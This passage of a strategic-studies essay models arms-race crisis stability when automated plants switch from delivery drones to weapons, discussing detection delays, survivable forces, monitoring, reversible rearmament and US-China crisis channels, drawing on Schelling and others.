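| 7 | Is still changing tools | Decides that A is rearming and starts its own switch | 1,000 and 1,000 |
| 21 | Begins delivering new drones | Is a week away from its first delivery | 1,000 and 1,000 |
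| 28 | Has added 700 drones | Begins delivering new drones | 1,700 and 1,000 |
| 42 | Has added 2,100 drones | Has added 1,400 drones | 3,100 and 2,400 |

The two states are most tempted to attack at different times. B has the most to gain from attacking between days 7 and 21, while the stocks are equal and A's plants have delivered nothing. A has the most to gain on day 28, when its lead peaks. Once A learns that B has noticed its rearmament, it has good reason to scatter its drones and put air defences around its plants, but B would see the same movements if A were about to attack.

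B also has to guess how far ahead A is. If B thinks A started 14 days earlier instead of 7, it will expect A's lead to peak at 2.4 to 1. A could tell B its true start date, but B might not believe it, or might be alarmed by it, as the Kaiser was when Nicholas II told him how long ago Russia had decided on its military measures.

On these numbers, B should probably wait, because its disadvantage is temporary and A's lead falls to 1.3 to 1 by day 42. Under Fearon's condition, a peaceful bargain also remains possible unless the gain from striking first exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war.

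Waiting would be much more dangerous if the plants made 1,000 drones a day, because on day 28 B would have 1,000 drones against A's 8,000. Slow detection would also make the crisis worse. If B took 28 days to notice the switch, A would have 3,800 drones before B had delivered its first new one.

In 1967, Israel could not keep its reservists away from work indefinitely. Automation would spare A and B that problem. They would lose some civilian output, but they could keep their plants making weapons for months. That would give diplomats more time, while each state added 100 drones a day to its stock.

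### What the neighbour could see

Almost every visible sign of B's exercise or A's rearmament also has an innocent explanation.

| What an observer sees | Civilian production | Military exercise | Rearmament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants buy many more motors, batteries and chips | A large order before a holiday | Replacing drones lost in training | Building up stocks of parts |
| Production stops for days, then runs all night | Switching to a new model | Filling an urgent repair order | Changing tools to make weapons |
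| Trucks carry crates from the plants to airfields | Delivering to air-freight customers | Supplying the units taking part | Sending weapons to launch sites |
| Drone operators return from leave | No obvious reason | Joining the exercise | Preparing to use the new weapons |
| Chemical plants ship more explosives | Supplying mines and quarries | Live firing | Filling warheads |

Explosives are probably the best clue, because delivery drones don't carry warheads. But A might not fill its warheads until the last few days, or it might have filled them before the crisis. B could act on early signs that may be innocent, or wait for clearer ones that may come too late.

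The armies of 1914 faced only part of this problem. Their preparations resembled an attack, which is one of the five conditions that make mobilization dangerous, but nobody could mistake calling up a million reservists for ordinary business.

### Forces and factories that can survive an attack

A standing force that could survive a surprise attack would do the most to let a government wait. *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (Schelling 1960) discusses making retaliatory forces more secure and "less in need of striking quickly". Schelling's *Arms and Influence* compares two ways of doing this. A state can launch its weapons on warning, before the enemy's arrive, or it can hide, scatter or harden them so that enough survive.

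When a warning of attack is uncertain, a government that relies on it must either act on what may be a false alarm or risk losing its weapons. If those weapons can survive an attack, the government has time to check the warning. Its enemy knows this, and so has less reason to panic too. Schelling's example was the Polaris missile submarine, which cost more than other systems because it was better protected from attack.

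The model gives a rough estimate of how large such a force would have to be. To keep A's lead from exceeding k to 1, each side needs S = rd/(k − 1) surviving weapons. With a 7-day head start and a limit of 1.5 to 1, each side needs 1,400 surviving drones if output is 100 a day, and 14,000 if output is 1,000 a day.

Keeping so many drones would be expensive, because they go out of date quickly, as Russia's Geran-3 did. Long-range drones could also attack the neighbour's factories, so a larger stock might alarm the government it was supposed to reassure. Short-range interceptors would be less alarming, but they could not deter an attack by threatening retaliation.

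Dispersal can protect factories as well as weapons. The United States spaced out its Minuteman missiles so that no single enemy weapon could destroy more than one. If ten plants each make complete drones, an attack that destroys one plant cuts output by a tenth. But if each plant makes a different essential part, losing one stops all drone production once stocks of that part run out.

Schelling warned that proposals to store warheads away from their missiles could create a "perverse" kind of dispersal, because an attacker could disable the weapon by destroying the missile, the warhead or the transport between them. A drone industry that relied on one supplier of magnets would have a similar weakness, however many assembly plants it had. To disperse production properly, a state would have to duplicate expensive machinery, accept smaller production runs and guard more sites, and monitoring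 would become harder.

### Watching the factories

Production monitoring would shorten the detection delay. If B noticed the switch after two days instead of seven, A's lead would peak at 1.2 to 1 instead of 1.7 to 1. Inspectors could visit plants, and analysts could compare satellite images with records of electricity use and explosives sales.

A state that opens its plants to inspectors also shows a possible enemy where to aim. Schelling made this point about inspecting warhead stores. Companies would worry about their commercial secrets. More sensitive monitoring would produce more false alarms, and if a state answered each one by switching its own plants to arms production, its rival would have a real reason to rearm.

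Some preparations would escape inspectors. Schelling thought that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezer compartment of his refrigerator, and that only a whistle-blower was likely to expose it. Bollfrass disagreed. He thought only the United States and Russia could conceivably hide enough material to stay close to having a bomb. Thousands of finished drones would be much harder to hide than a lump of plutonium, but a warehouse full of motors and chips would not look suspicious.

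Detecting rearmament is also easier than stopping it. In the passages that Isegoria reproduces, Schelling considers an international force that polices a disarmed world, and calls halting a major country's rearmament the "knottiest strategic problem" it would face. A threat to use nuclear weapons as soon as a country began to rearm would have very little credibility, and a blockade would work only against a vulnerable country. That leaves measures such as invasion, which is a problem for Bollfrass, whose disarmed world depends on swift enforcement.

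### Plans that can stop

Some weapons put pressure on a government to use them once they are ready. Schelling's example was early missiles that used refrigerated liquid fuel. Crews might need between fifteen minutes and an hour to fuel one, and it could not stay fuelled indefinitely. Because the missiles could soon become less ready, a government had a reason either to fire them once they were fuelled or not to begin fuelling them at all. Solid-fuel missiles did not have this problem.

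A reversible rearmament plan would let a government pause at certain points without losing the progress it had made. Plants could make airframes and engines but wait to fit warheads, and they could keep enough civilian tooling to go back to making delivery drones. Each pause would delay rearmament, and a government that paused alone could fall behind its rivals. Storing the warheads separately would also give an attacker more targets.

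Governments can show restraint without a formal agreement. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union apparently avoided drastic alert measures, possibly on purpose. A government that does this will be less prepared if its rival attacks anyway.

Factories are harder to stop than armies in one respect, because an army reaches full strength once it has called up all its reservists, but a factory can go on making weapons as long as parts arrive. A and B would therefore have to agree on the number of weapons at which to stop.

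Schelling tentatively suggested something similar, a crash "rearmament agreement" that would let both sides build small deterrent arsenals. The inspectors who had been checking disarmament would then check the new arsenals. In the hypothetical crisis, A and B might agree on 1,700 drones each. A would reach that number on day 28 and B on day 35, so A would have to leave its plants idle for a week and trust B to stop at 1,700. They would also have to negotiate the deal within days, and it would work only if inspectors already had access to the plants.

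Another difficulty is how visible preparations should be. Schelling recalled that Cold War strategists wanted urgent preparations to go unnoticed, so as not to alarm the enemy, but also to be so obvious that the enemy could see when none were under way. He thought that, on balance, they had agreed to leave as little as possible to mobilize in a crisis. A plant that can switch quickly from civilian goods to weapons goes against this advice. The switch might go unnoticed and so cause no alarm, but a neighbour could not easily confirm that it had not happened.

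### Crisis channels

A direct line between governments would let B ask about unusual production before responding to it. Washington and Moscow set up their hot line after the Cuban missile crisis. Schelling called it at least a ceremony that acknowledged the problem.

The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical. The American statement uses "SI incidents" instead of the Chinese statement's "AI incidents" because President Donald Trump prefers the term "super intelligence".

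Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for an alert or what each side would tell the other. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the wider AI dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

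Even with clear rules, this channel might not cover rearmament. Bessent spoke of prompt warnings about serious incidents involving AI models. A model that disrupted an automated factory might count as such an incident, but a government's decision to make weapons there probably would not.

Military contacts would be more useful for that purpose. The two countries also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) reports that their working group on the subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. But disagreements inside the US administration were slowing the talks, according to South China Morning Post reporting summarized in Церковный's *США и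 Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026).

A communication channel cannot prove that a message is true. In July 1914 the Russian chief of staff misled the German military attaché despite giving him his word of honour. In the hypothetical crisis, B would have more reason to believe A's denial if inspectors could visit the plants that day.
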